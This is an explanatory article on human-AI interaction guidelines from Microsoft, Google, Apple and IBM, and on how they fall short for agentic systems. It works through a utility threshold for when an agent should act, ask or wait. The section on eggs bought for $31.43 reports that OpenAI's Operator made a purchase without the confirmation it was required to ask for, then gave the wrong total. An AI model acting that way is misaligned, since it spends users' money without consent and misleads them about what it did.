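# Human-AI interaction guidelines and their limits for agentic systems

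## What interaction guidelines are and what makes a system agentic

Human-AI interaction guidelines are short rules about how a product that uses artificial intelligence (AI) should behave towards the people who use it. A typical rule, "Support efficient dismissal", means that people should be able to dismiss an unwanted suggestion easily. Designers consult these rules while planning a product, and evaluators use them afterwards to look for faults. The best known are 18 rules from a team at Microsoft, which Amershi, Weld and colleagues published as *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019).

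The team tested its guidelines on features such as web search, music recommendations and autocomplete. Many AI products now also carry out tasks for the user, such as opening websites, filling in forms, editing files and spending money, often while the user is busy with something else. A guideline that works for recommending songs may or may not work for these products.

### Guidelines, principles and patterns

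Interface advice varies in detail, and principles such as "build trust" are among the least specific. Amershi and colleagues dropped that one while narrowing down 168 candidate recommendations because it was too vague to design for directly. An evaluator cannot identify where on a screen a product builds trust or fails to, but can check whether the product makes clear how often it may be wrong, which may eventually earn it some trust.

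The team phrased every surviving guideline as a rule of action of about three to ten words that starts with a verb and contains no conjunctions, followed by one sentence of explanation. A rule with a conjunction can be hard to apply. For example, a product that is easy to dismiss but hard to correct would both follow and violate the early draft "allow efficient invocation, correction, and dismissal", so the team split it into three rules.

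Here, a guideline is a short rule about how a system behaves towards its user that an evaluator can check by inspecting the interface. Amershi and colleagues therefore left out advice on how a system should weigh the benefits, drawbacks and uncertainty of an action before taking it, since developers settle that when they build the model and an evaluator cannot see it on the screen. This omission matters more for a product that spends money than for one that recommends songs.

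A design pattern is a more concrete, reusable solution to a recurring problem. The idea comes from architecture. In the 1970s, Christopher Alexander and his colleagues observed that people gravitate to rooms with daylight from two sides, so they recommended windows in at least two outer walls of every room. Dearden and Finlay (2006), in *Pattern Languages in HCI*, followed the idea into human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. They define a pattern as a description, in a fixed format, of a recurring problem, the setting in which it arises, and the core that all good solutions share.

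The tenth of the 2019 guidelines, "Scope services when in doubt", does not specify how a designer should do that. Microsoft's *Pattern 10A* recommends that a system ask before acting when it is uncertain what the user wants, either with a question or by offering a few options. The pattern requires that the system be able to compute its own uncertainty, and it warns that every such question interrupts the user. Microsoft's *HAX Design Library*, an online collection, has two more patterns under the same guideline: collect the user's preferences at the start, or fall back on some other strategy.

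Dearden and Finlay concede that patterns are hard to tell apart from guidelines, although guidelines do not state the problem they address. They also note a complaint that many interface patterns record common practice, which is not necessarily good practice. Patterns for newer AI products are open to the same doubt. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 systems and grouped their interface elements into six patterns based on similar function and repeated use. These patterns include visible plans and controls for taking over from the system. Repeated use is evidence that designers like a solution, but it is not enough to show that the solution helps anyone.

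### Finding faults without test users

In heuristic evaluation, evaluators inspect an interface against a list of guidelines and record where it follows or violates each one. Nielsen and Molich (1990) proposed the method in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces* because hardly anyone was testing software on real users. Only 6% of Danish companies with software projects used the "thinking aloud" method, in which test users talk through what they are doing, and none used any other kind of user experiment. Written rules did little to help, because the large collections of the day held about a thousand of them and intimidated developers. Nielsen and Molich used nine, such as "Provide feedback", "Be consistent" and "Prevent errors".

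Each evaluator goes through the interface alone and writes down the problems, and then somebody merges the reports. Merging matters because individual evaluators miss many problems. In four experiments with students and computer professionals, none of them usability experts, the average evaluator found 51%, 38%, 26% and 20% of the known problems. Weak evaluators sometimes caught hard problems that strong ones had missed, so the merged lists were much better than the individual ones. Nielsen and Molich expected five evaluators to find about two thirds of the problems. They recommended using three to five, and advised teams to use any further resources for other methods.

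The method's inventors acknowledged that it has limits. They scored the reports against a list of problems they had compiled and then expanded with those the evaluators found, but they never checked whether these problems troubled ordinary users. They also tested only small interfaces. The two lowest scores came from telephone services with spoken menus, where each message is gone once the caller has heard it, so an evaluator can't study it at length. Software that clicks its way through a website presents a somewhat similar difficulty, because the moment of interest passes and may not recur in the next run.

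### Why AI strains the older rules

Two of the older usability rules cause most of the problems for AI systems, and both still apply. Nielsen Norman Group's *Jakob's Ten Usability Heuristics*, a widely used successor to the list of nine, includes consistency (users should not have to wonder whether different words or actions mean the same thing) and error prevention (the best designs stop problems from occurring). Ordinary software can satisfy both. For example, a "save" button does the same thing every time, and a date field can reject 31 February.

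Amershi and colleagues give several reasons why AI components are hard to keep consistent. Their outputs are probabilistic and depend on conditions that the user may not notice, such as the lighting or noise in a room. Outputs also vary between people, so a personalised search engine gives two users different answers to the same query. They change over time too, as when an autocomplete feature suggests new words after an update to its language model. Errors are also hard to prevent, because a system that acts on uncertain inferences will get some of them wrong however careful the designer is. This is presumably why much more of the advice for AI products concerns what happens after a mistake (dismissing, correcting, explaining) than how to avoid one.

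Better models have narrowed this gap without closing it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer correctly on all four tries at each of four close variants of a question, and the average for the same five models fell to 85.8%. Because they chose questions that some model had already gotten wrong, these figures don't indicate error rates in everyday use. They do show that a user learns much less from seeing an AI feature work once than from seeing a "save" button work once.

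Systems that take many steps can vary in more ways. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run the same task repeatedly and measure separately whether the outcome, the sequence of actions and the cost are consistent. They score the consistency of outcomes as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and average the scores over tasks. A system that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, because its outcome is predictable. One that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores only 0.64. Across 15 models, they found that about two years of rising accuracy had brought only small improvements in overall reliability. The study dates from early 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

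### What makes a system agentic

An agentic system, or agent, is an AI system that pursues a user's goal over several steps and acts through tools with limited supervision. Feng and colleagues used four criteria to choose their 22 systems. Two were practical and required the system to be interactive and open to public inspection. The other two defined what makes a system agentic. It had to plan, reason and act over two or more steps, and it had to use outside software to do things that a language model cannot do alone.

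An agent works in a loop. The user states a goal, and the model drafts a plan, sometimes only a few lines long. The model then issues a tool call, which is a request to run something outside itself, such as a search, a command or a purchase. Other software carries out the request and returns a result, such as a web page or an error message. The model reads the result, revises the plan if necessary, and issues the next call. The loop continues until the model treats the goal as met, stops without meeting it, or requests input from the user. Some agents also hand parts of the job to other agents, which run their own loops.

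The 2019 guidelines instead address AI-infused features, meaning product features that expose an AI capability directly to the user. Read literally, that definition would cover agents too, but most of the features that Amershi and colleagues tested produce one output and leave the next move to a person. When a shop recommends a product or a map proposes a route, the user looks at the suggestion and decides what to do, so a bad one wastes only a glance. An agent uses the output of one step as the input to the next, possibly without anyone having looked at it.

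There is no sharp line between agentic systems and other AI systems. An email filter that hides unimportant messages acts without asking, and a voice assistant that sets a reminder takes an action in the world. Both features were included in the 2019 tests. But these are single actions, and mostly easy to reverse. An agent takes many actions in sequence, some of which are hard to reverse.

### Buying museum tickets

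Suppose a user asks an agent to buy museum tickets for a family on Saturday. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar errand to explain Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser for its user. The job has five steps.

| Step | What could go wrong | What a person could see or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Find the museum | The agent chooses a reseller's website | The written plan; the user can insist on the official site |
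| Check opening hours | The museum is closed that Saturday | The page with the hours, live or in a screenshot |
| Choose ticket types | The agent guesses the children's ages | A question from the agent before it chooses |
| Fill the basket | The tickets are for the wrong day | The basket; the user can take over the browser and correct it |
| Pay | The money goes on tickets that the family cannot use | A request for consent; the user can refuse |

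Each entry in the last column is a possible point of involvement, a moment when a person can see, approve, change or stop what the agent does. In Magentic-UI, for example, users can edit the plan before work starts, take over the browser at any time, and approve actions that the agent could not reverse. An agent's autonomy level is how much it does between such points, and it varies widely between products.

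A point of involvement helps only if the person notices what is wrong when it arrives. The final consent request might show four tickets and a price with no visible error, while the notice about the Saturday closure is on a page the agent opened three steps earlier. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw a similar problem when they gave twelve employees of a technology firm another family outing to plan. The participants had to work out how much annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save over daily tickets. They could edit the plan and step in whenever they liked, but ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong result.

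An agent can also fail to stop for confirmation when it should. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, made a purchase without asking its user to confirm it.

The older guidelines apply unevenly to an errand like this. "Support efficient dismissal" suits a song recommendation, which disappears when the user ignores it, but ignoring a non-refundable ticket does not undo the purchase. "Make clear why the system did what it did" still applies, but the system may now have to explain thirty actions instead of one, to a user who wanted to be spared the work. Which rules written for single outputs still protect the user when the system also acts between outputs?

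## The established guidelines and how they were tested

Amershi and colleagues published a full account of how they chose and tested Microsoft's 18 guidelines. They grouped the guidelines by when each one matters to a user. The examples in the table come from practitioners who tested the guidelines on real products.

| Stage | Guideline | In plain words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initially | 1. Make clear what the system can do | Tell people what the feature is for | An activity tracker lists everything it measures |
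| | 2. Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | Tell people how often it gets things wrong | A music app introduces songs with "we think you'll like" |
| During interaction | 3. Time services based on context | Act or interrupt at a suitable moment | Route guidance keeps pace with the driver's location |
| | 4. Show contextually relevant information | Fit what is on the screen to the current task | A search for a film brings up today's showings nearby |
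| | 5. Match relevant social norms | Behave as people in that culture and situation expect | A walking route avoids busy roads |
| | 6. Mitigate social biases | Avoid unfair stereotypes | Autocomplete offers both "him" and "her" |
| When wrong | 7. Support efficient invocation | Make the feature easy to call up | A spoken command wakes a voice assistant |
| | 8. Support efficient dismissal | Make it easy to ignore or close | Shop recommendations sit low on the page |
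| | 9. Support efficient correction | Make its mistakes easy to fix | The user drags a map marker to where the car really is |
| | 10. Scope services when in doubt | Ask, or do less, when unsure what the user wants | Autocomplete offers a few words instead of inserting one |
| | 11. Make clear why the system did what it did | Give people access to an explanation | A shop has a "Why recommended" link |
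| Over time | 12. Remember recent interactions | Let people refer back to what they just did | After a search for an actor, "who is he married to" works |
| | 13. Learn from user behavior | Adapt to what the person does | Each song added to a playlist brings new suggestions |
| | 14. Update and adapt cautiously | Avoid sudden, disruptive changes | Search results keep their order when the user returns to them |
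| | 15. Encourage granular feedback | Let people react to single outputs | The user marks one email as important |
| | 16. Convey the consequences of user actions | Show how an action will change later behaviour | After a "dislike", a message promises fewer such songs |
| | 17. Provide global controls | Offer settings for what the system monitors and does | A photo app lets users switch on location history |
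| | 18. Notify users about changes | Announce new or altered abilities | A map app points out important new features |

These stages follow a person's growing familiarity with a product rather than the steps of a task, so none of them covers the time when an agent is working and its user is doing something else. Eight of the 18 guidelines correspond to principles that Eric Horvitz, a member of the team, proposed in 1999 for software that shares the initiative with its user.

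Following one guideline can make another harder to follow. A complex model may learn well from what its user does (guideline 13), but its complexity may make it harder for designers to tell the user what effect each action will have (guideline 16). Microsoft's own summary, *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, warns teams against using the list as a simple checklist, partly because of trade-offs like this.

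Microsoft still publishes the same 18 guidelines in 2026, as part of its Human-AI Experience (HAX) Toolkit. Besides the Design Library and its patterns, Amershi and colleagues offer a workbook for deciding which guidelines a team should prioritise and how to implement them.

### From 168 recommendations to 18 guidelines

The team gathered its 168 candidate recommendations from scholarly papers, public articles and industry advice, and compared the industry advice with reviews and bug reports from Microsoft's customers. Three members grouped the candidates into 35 concepts. They then dropped 15 that were too vague, too specific to one kind of product, or not particular to AI. They dropped "Establish that the bot is not human" because it was too specific. It would apply more widely now, since an agent may email a restaurant or a supplier on its user's behalf, and the recipient needs to know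 that the sender is not human.

Eleven team members then tested the remaining 20 guidelines on 13 products and features, including email filters, photo organisers and a social network's news feed. They used a modified heuristic evaluation, inspecting the products to find faults in the guidelines rather than in the products. For example, several team members confused an early version of guideline 17, "allow coarse controls", with the guideline about corrections, so the team added the word "global".

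After this test, the team also dropped "informing the user when to take control" and "fallback to a human where appropriate" as separate guidelines. It had found few products that followed either one, and it decided that both were instances of guideline 10, "Scope services when in doubt".

This merger leaves out a case that matters for agents. The explanation attached to guideline 10 is about a system that is uncertain of its user's goals. An agent that books train tickets may need a person's help even when its user's goal is clear, because the website requires a password or the payment page keeps failing. An evaluator who takes guideline 10 literally would have no reason to check how the agent hands over to a person in such a case.

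Amershi and colleagues also dropped the advice to "be especially conservative in the beginning". They saw no sign of it in any of the 13 products and, as with the advice on weighing benefits and drawbacks, left it to the people who build the model. In an agent, this caution could be quite visible. A shopping agent, for example, might ask before every purchase in its first month and less often after that.

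These were sensible decisions for a list that evaluators would use on existing products. But they mean the list reflects the products of about 2018. Few of those products needed a rule about returning control to users, because users had mostly kept it.

### Forty-nine practitioners and twenty products

For the main study, the team recruited 49 people, mostly researchers and designers, who had worked in or studied HCI for at least a year. It found them through mailing lists at a large software company, though 11 were interns from universities around the world. The team chose 20 popular products, two in each of ten categories, and picked one AI feature from each product. Only two of the products were Microsoft's.

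Each participant examined one feature of a product they already knew. For every guideline, they decided whether it applied, looked for places where the feature followed or violated it, and rated each example on a five-point scale from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied". The researchers then removed duplicates and corrected misunderstandings, such as when participants wrote "does not apply" but meant that they had found no example.

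That left 785 responses. In 313 of them a product followed a guideline, in 277 it violated one, and 89 were neutral. In the other 106, the participant judged that the guideline did not apply. These counts do not measure how often products comply, because the researchers asked for examples of both applications and violations and paid extra for screenshots of either.

The counts are more useful for comparing guidelines. Participants found many products that made clear what they could do, showed information relevant to the task, or remembered recent interactions (guidelines 1, 4 and 12). Products often failed to make clear how well they worked, explain what they had done, or offer global controls (2, 11 and 17). Missing explanations were among the most common violations, despite a large body of research on how to provide explanations. One participant wrote about a shop's recommendations, "I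 have no idea why this is being shown to me."

Guideline 3, on timing, was among those that participants most often judged irrelevant. Many of the features appeared only when the user asked for them, so they could not interrupt at a bad moment. Many agents act unprompted, and the team expected this guideline to matter more for products that do.

Participants disagreed about the guidelines on social norms and biases (5 and 6). One thought that a navigation app could hardly be biased, while another pointed out that the app had no setting for walking speed and so treated all walkers as healthy. Participants also rated these two guidelines the least clear. Amershi and colleagues concluded that recognizing such problems may require a diverse group of evaluators or special training.

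Some guidelines were hard to check by inspection. Nobody reported an example of guideline 10 in the two social networks, or of guideline 14, on cautious updates, in the two activity trackers. One participant explained that judging guideline 10 requires using the product for a long time and perhaps knowing how it works internally, presumably because an outsider cannot tell when the system is in doubt. This is a problem for applying the list to agents, because guideline 10 also contains the team's rules about handing over to a person.

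Participants mistook one guideline for another 56 times, so the team reworded nine of them. Eleven experienced designers and researchers compared the old and new versions and preferred the new wording for eight of the nine. Five of the eleven still found guidelines 1 and 2 hard to tell apart.

The study gives good evidence that the guidelines are relevant to a range of products and that professionals can understand them. It did not test whether the guidelines help users, for example by measuring whether people made fewer mistakes, finished more tasks or noticed more errors with a product that followed them.

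### Setting a reminder

The closest thing to an agent in the study was a voice assistant that could create a reminder with a due date. Five participants tested this feature on two assistants. One did not recognize the request "set a reminder for next week" and accepted only a fixed phrasing. The other did not detect that it had created the same reminder to drink water twice, but it showed each new reminder on a screen where the user could tap to edit it.

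Voice assistants also received the most "does not apply" responses of any category. The team noted that some guidelines do not directly apply to products without a graphical interface, and thought such products might need additional guidelines. An agent that works in the background for an hour raises a similar problem, because its user may not be looking at any interface for most of that time.

A duplicate reminder wastes a few seconds of the user's time. Amershi and colleagues did not extend their results to more serious cases, and wrote that products may need specialised guidelines where the risks are high or the regulation is strict, as with surgical robots, partly self-driving cars and financial systems. An agent with access to its user's bank account, even one sold as a shopping assistant, arguably counts as a financial system.

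"Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction" also acknowledges that its guidelines only begin to deal with ethics. A system could match social norms and avoid stereotypes and still seriously damage somebody's livelihood.

### Do people prefer products that follow the guidelines?

In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) ran 18 studies, one for each guideline, with crowd workers in the United States. Each participant read short descriptions of two fictional products, Kelso and Ione, which were identical except that one followed the guideline and the other violated it. Participants rated both products on 13 measures, such as trust, usefulness and feeling in control, then chose one and explained why.

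In the study of guideline 1, for example, both products had a feature that coached users on their presentations. One product described the feature as commenting on speaking speed, filler words and inappropriate language. The other described it only as improving the user's presentation style. Of the 64 people whose answers counted, 55 preferred the first product.

Two of the 18 studies failed because the descriptions did not make the intended difference clear. In the remaining studies, 904 of 1,043 participants (87%) chose the product that followed the guideline. The share ranged from 61% for guideline 4 (show contextually relevant information) to 98% for guideline 11 (explain what the system did). These figures do not rank the guidelines, because each study described a different product or feature.

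The ratings were more mixed than the choices. Li and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from whether the product followed the guideline, and treated 26% or more as a large effect. Being able to correct the system's suggestions (guideline 9) accounted for about 32% of the variation in how much people felt in control. For guideline 1, none of the 13 ratings showed a statistically significant difference, despite the clear preference.

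The study of guideline 2 was one of those that failed. The good product introduced its slide designs as ones "you might like" and the bad product as ones "you will like". Of 60 participants, 22 could not tell the descriptions apart, and another 20 noticed the wording but did not take it as a sign of how well the product worked. In the 2019 study, a practitioner had accepted almost the same phrase, "we think you'll like", as a clear application of this guideline. A product can therefore pass a professional's inspection even though most of its users miss the warning.

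In the test of guideline 11, people rated their trust in a spreadsheet program higher when it offered an explanation of its recommendations, even though the description they read didn't include the explanation. Li and colleagues warn that users may trust a system merely because it offers an explanation, even an uninformative one. An agent could therefore satisfy guideline 11 with a fluent account of its reasons and leave its user less inclined to check its work.

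Participants also disagreed about control. In the study of guideline 3, one email program held back notifications when it detected that the user was busy. On average, people felt more in control with this program, and 81% preferred it. But five of the 13 who chose the other program did so because they wanted to keep control themselves, and three more disliked the monitoring the feature requires. Participants also raised privacy concerns in the studies of guidelines 4 and 12, which rely on information about the user's work or recent activity.

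These studies are fairly weak evidence about outcomes. The participants read descriptions of products but never used them. In most of the studies, it made no significant difference whether the description said that the product worked well "most of the time" or only "sometimes", and Li and colleagues suspect that reading about mistakes is a poor substitute for the frustration of experiencing them. Many of the comparisons also made the product that followed the guideline an easy choice. If two slide editors are the same except that one has an extra button for dismissing suggestions, and the button has no drawback, there is little reason to choose the other. Two of the four researchers had also helped to write the guidelines, and the participants were more favourable to AI than the American public.

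The researchers chose office software because its stakes were moderate. They thought the effects might be too small to notice in music recommendations, and that experts, not consumers, should evaluate products that can cause extreme harm. The high-risk areas that the 2019 team had set aside therefore remained untested.

Averages can hide differences between users too. In *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans*, Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed the data from the 16 successful studies, dividing 1,016 participants by five aspects of how they approach technology, such as their attitude to risk and whether they learn by tinkering. They found 112 patterns that were not visible in the pooled results, including differences between risk-averse and risk-tolerant people. A designer who applies a guideline in the way that suits the average user may therefore serve cautious users badly.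 The same problem could arise in deciding how often an agent should stop to ask the user.

### Google's and Apple's guidance

Google and Apple published their own guidance in May and June 2019, within weeks of Microsoft's paper. In *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2020) counted 113 guidelines from Google, 59 from Apple and 18 from Microsoft. They sorted the guidelines into twelve categories and compared how much of each company's advice fell into each category.

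Advice on the interface and on running a finished product, which includes handling errors and feedback, dominates all three companies' guidelines in roughly equal proportions. All three companies expect their systems to make mistakes and give extensive advice on what to do about them.

Of the three sets of guidelines, Google's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019) covers how a team builds the system in the most detail. The company's People + AI Research (PAIR) team wrote it for product managers as well as designers. Its chapters follow the development of a product, beginning with whether AI meets a real user need and which data the team should collect. Wright and colleagues found that Google gave far more attention than the other two to training data and the model, which Microsoft's team had mostly left out. The guidebook is therefore more useful to a team deciding what to build, but less suitable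 for inspecting a finished product.

Apple concentrates on the details of the interface. Its 2019 guidance covered what a product takes in from people, such as corrections and ratings, and what it gives them, such as multiple options and indications of confidence. Only Apple had rules on calibration, when a product adjusts itself to a new user. It told designers never to ask people to calibrate more than once and to let them cancel at any time.

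The evidence behind the three sets of guidelines differs as well. Wright and colleagues found that only Microsoft had explained how it developed and evaluated its guidelines. Google drew on academic research and on more than a hundred people, including members of its own product teams, but published no user study. Apple cited neither research nor data, so readers must rely on the company's reputation for design. Wright and colleagues also called many of the guidelines aspirational and suggested studying how far the companies follow their own advice.

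Google PAIR updated the guidebook in May 2021, and that edition includes design patterns, case studies and workshop materials alongside the chapters. Google had updated it again by 2024. *People-centered AI*, a session at Google's developer conference, presented the new version as a guide to building generative AI products. Apple now has separate guidelines for generative AI and machine learning.

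Much of the newer advice still concerns single features. *Design AI user experiences*, Google's web.dev guidance for people who build websites, gives the example of a shop that displays an AI summary of customer reviews. The summary looks different from the reviews so shoppers do not mistake it for something a customer wrote.

### IBM's principles for generative AI

The older guidelines fit less well with generative AI, which produces new text, images, music or code. Weisz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, describe how IBM developed a separate set for it. They argue that earlier guidelines were mostly written for classification, where a system sorts things into groups, such as important and unimportant emails. Google's advice on weighing false positives against false negatives makes sense for an email filter, but a generated poem can't be classed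 as a false positive or a false negative.

They accept that Microsoft's guidelines are easier to adapt, but see problems there too. A designer can hardly "make clear what the system can do" when a large model has abilities that its developers did not anticipate. And someone who only wants a good picture may not care why the system drew it that way. This second objection is weaker for agents, because a user may well want to know why an agent chose one hotel over another, especially if the booking is non-refundable.

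IBM's set has six principles, each with four strategies for putting it into practice.

| Principle | Aim | One of its strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Design responsibly | Solve a real problem and limit harm | Decide whether to expose or restrict abilities beyond the intended use |
| Design for mental models | Teach people how to work with the system | Explain that one prompt can produce different outputs |
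| Design for appropriate trust and reliance | Help people judge when to rely on an output | Slow the user down at important decisions |
| Design for generative variability | Help people manage several differing outputs | Point out how the outputs differ |
| Design for co-creation | Let people influence what the system produces | Let both the user and the system edit the result |
| Design for imperfection | Help people deal with outputs that fall short | Make uncertainty visible |

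The first three principles are new interpretations of older concerns, and the last three address features of generative AI. Most of the strategies are specific enough for an evaluator to check on the screen. A few, such as studying users' needs, describe how a team should work, which an outsider cannot inspect.

Weisz and colleagues consider an output imperfect if it contains a flaw, such as a bug in code, or if it is sound but misses what the user had in mind. The second kind occurs because the user's intention, the prompt and the model's response do not quite match. The researchers expect this mismatch to remain even if better models eliminate the flaws. The same should hold for agents. A more capable agent will make fewer mistakes filling out a form, but it still has to find out whether a user who asks for "a cheap flight" would accept one that leaves at five in the morning.

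IBM's team tested its principles much as Microsoft had. Eighteen IBM practitioners examined nine products, including ChatGPT, the image generator Midjourney and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and found 286 examples of the principles in use. Two IBM product teams, with four and ten members, then applied the principles to their own work and came up with 102 ideas for improvements. In a final survey, the average clarity rating was 4.58 out of 5, up from 4.29 before the last round of rewording. Like those of the 2019 study, these results show that designers find the advice relevant, clear and helpful for generating ideas. IBM's team did not test whether the resulting products are better for the people who use them.

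The publishers picture somewhat different users. Microsoft's user is in the middle of something else when a feature offers a suggestion, and can take it, fix it or ignore it. Apple's user spends more time training the product by rating, correcting and calibrating it. Google's guidebook deals at length with people who do not have the product yet, whose needs a team should study before it builds anything. IBM's user writes a prompt, compares the results and edits the best one, either to produce a finished piece of work or to explore ideas.

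IBM's maker may be the closest of these to the user of an agent, because both state what they want and leave the method to the system. But the maker normally sees a draft before anything happens. Only one strategy in IBM's set, slowing users down at important decisions, anticipates systems with more serious consequences. Four of the 18 practitioners, who were looking at image and music generators, thought the whole principle of appropriate trust was irrelevant to their product. It is clearly relevant to an agent that can spend money, and the designer has to work out which decisions justify the delay.

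## When a system should act, ask or wait

Designers were working out which decisions justify a delay long before software could spend its user's money. In the 1990s, interface researchers disagreed about how much a computer should do unprompted. One group wanted to build agents that watch the user and take over parts of the task. Another preferred to improve direct manipulation, in which people do the work themselves by acting on visible objects, such as dragging a file into a folder. In 1999, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* proposed combining the two.

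In mixed initiative, either the person or the system may take the next step. With pure direct manipulation, a calendar stays empty until its user clicks on a day and types. With full automation, software reads the user's email and books meetings without asking first. A mixed-initiative calendar might draft an appointment when an email suggests one, then let the user correct, save or ignore it. The user could still enter appointments by hand.

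Horvitz's test system, LookOut, worked much like this within Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the words how likely the user was to want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted an appointment, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft. It could interpret "tomorrow" in a message sent yesterday as today.

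Horvitz illustrated most of his 12 principles with LookOut.

| Principle | In practice |
|---|---|
| 1. Provide automation of real value | The user no longer has to open the calendar, find the day and type the details |
| 2. Consider uncertainty about the user's goals | LookOut estimates how likely the user is to want an appointment |
| 3. Consider the user's attention | It gives the user time to read the message first |
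| 4. Weigh costs, benefits and uncertainty | It compares the expected value of acting, asking and waiting |
| 5. Use dialogue to resolve key uncertainties | It asks whether the user wants an appointment |
| 6. Allow direct invocation and termination | It starts at the click of an icon and stops at "go away" |
| 7. Minimise the cost of poor guesses | A question that gets no answer disappears after a while |
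| 8. Match precision to uncertainty | It shows a whole week when it cannot identify the day |
| 9. Let the user refine the result | The draft appointment stays open for editing |
| 10. Behave in socially appropriate ways | It makes an apologetic gesture before it disappears |
| 11. Remember recent interactions | Users can refer back to things that came up a moment ago |
| 12. Keep learning | It stores new messages as examples of what leads to scheduling |

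The fourth, which contains the paper's mathematics, is the kind of advice that Microsoft's team left out of its 18 guidelines.

Horvitz also measured how long several users spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service. The time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with a long email. Horvitz showed that such a system is feasible, but did not report whether it helped people schedule meetings faster or more accurately.

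### The threshold for acting

Suppose LookOut estimates a probability *p* that the user wants an appointment (goal G) and must decide whether to draft one (action A). Each of the four possible outcomes has a utility *u*, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. For example, *u*(A,¬G) is the utility of drafting an appointment that the user does not want, where ¬ means "not".

The expected utility of an option is the average of its outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

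- acting: *p* · *u*(A,G) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(A,¬G)
- not acting: *p* · *u*(¬A,G) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(¬A,¬G)

The system should act when the first sum is larger. Rearranging the terms makes this easier to interpret. Let *b* = *u*(A,G) − *u*(¬A,G), the benefit of acting when the user wants it. Let *h* = *u*(¬A,¬G) − *u*(A,¬G), the harm of acting when the user does not. Acting is better when *p* · *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) · *h*, which happens when *p* exceeds the threshold

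*p*\* = *h* / (*h* + *b*).

If an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the system should act once the probability *p* that the user has the goal exceeds 0.5. If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm, *p* has to exceed 0.9.

The threshold rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted window then does more harm. It falls on a large screen, where the window may not cover anything important. It also falls when the user is in a hurry, because going without help then does more harm.

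Asking is a third option, with its own two utilities. Asking before a wanted action is usually slightly worse than doing it, but asking before an unwanted action is much better than doing it. This normally produces two thresholds for *p*. The system should wait below the lower one, ask between them, and act above the upper one. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly.

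*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends the method to any number of options. On a graph of expected utility against *p*, each option is a straight line, and the best choice at any value of *p* is the option whose line is highest. Some options may never be highest, so for some combinations of utilities a system should never ask.

### A dozen eggs for $31.43

The Operator purchase that Rabanser and colleagues cite is a good test of this rule. Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" in *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025). He gave it his address and his logins for grocery delivery services, which held his credit card details.

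Operator found eggs for $5.99 at one service, but the minimum order was $20, so it switched to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and a tip and fees brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported the order only afterwards, and gave the wrong total.

To apply the rule, let *p* be the probability that Fowler wanted Operator to buy the eggs. The utilities below are invented for illustration.

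| Option | He wants the eggs | He only wants the price | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9*p* |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.1*p* |
| Report the price and stop | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.3*p* |

Stopping is worth 0.6 if he wants the eggs, because he now knows the price and can order them himself. If Operator could only buy or stop, it should buy when *p* is above two thirds. If it can also ask, asking is best for any *p* between 0.25 and 0.875. At *p* = 0.5, for example, buying is worth 0.55, stopping 0.75 and asking 0.85. A request to "find" eggs that also mentions delivery and comes with an address could easily mean either "buy them" or "just look for them", so Operator should ask under almost any sensible estimate of *p*.

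The goal also needs to be defined carefully, because someone who would happily pay $6 for eggs may not want them for $31. The system should estimate the probability that the user wants this purchase at this price, and that estimate should have fallen as the fees went up.

If the shop allows free cancellation, an unwanted purchase does much less harm. Raising the utility of an unwanted purchase from 0.1 to 0.7 lowers the upper threshold, so asking is best only when the probability that the user wants the purchase is between 0.25 and 0.5. At a utility of 0.8, an unwanted purchase is no worse than an unnecessary question, so asking is never the best choice. An agent can therefore ask fewer questions when its actions are easy to undo.

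There is no sign that Operator weighed utilities like these. OpenAI had given it a simpler rule, to request confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. This amounts to setting the upper threshold for purchases at 1. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was still investigating why it sometimes failed to send confirmations. Better estimates of what Fowler wanted would not have fixed that problem, since the agent should have asked him regardless.

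### Where the numbers come from

LookOut had to recognise only one kind of goal. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half relevant to the calendar and half not. An agent that accepts any request in ordinary language has no fixed list of goals, so nobody can collect 500 examples of each.

Researchers now often let the language model supply the probabilities. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to assign a probability to each thing the user might want. For every question it could ask, the model predicts the possible answers and estimates how each would change those probabilities. The value of information is the expected utility of the best action after hearing the answer, minus that of the best action now. The agent asks a question when this value outweighs the burden of interrupting the user.

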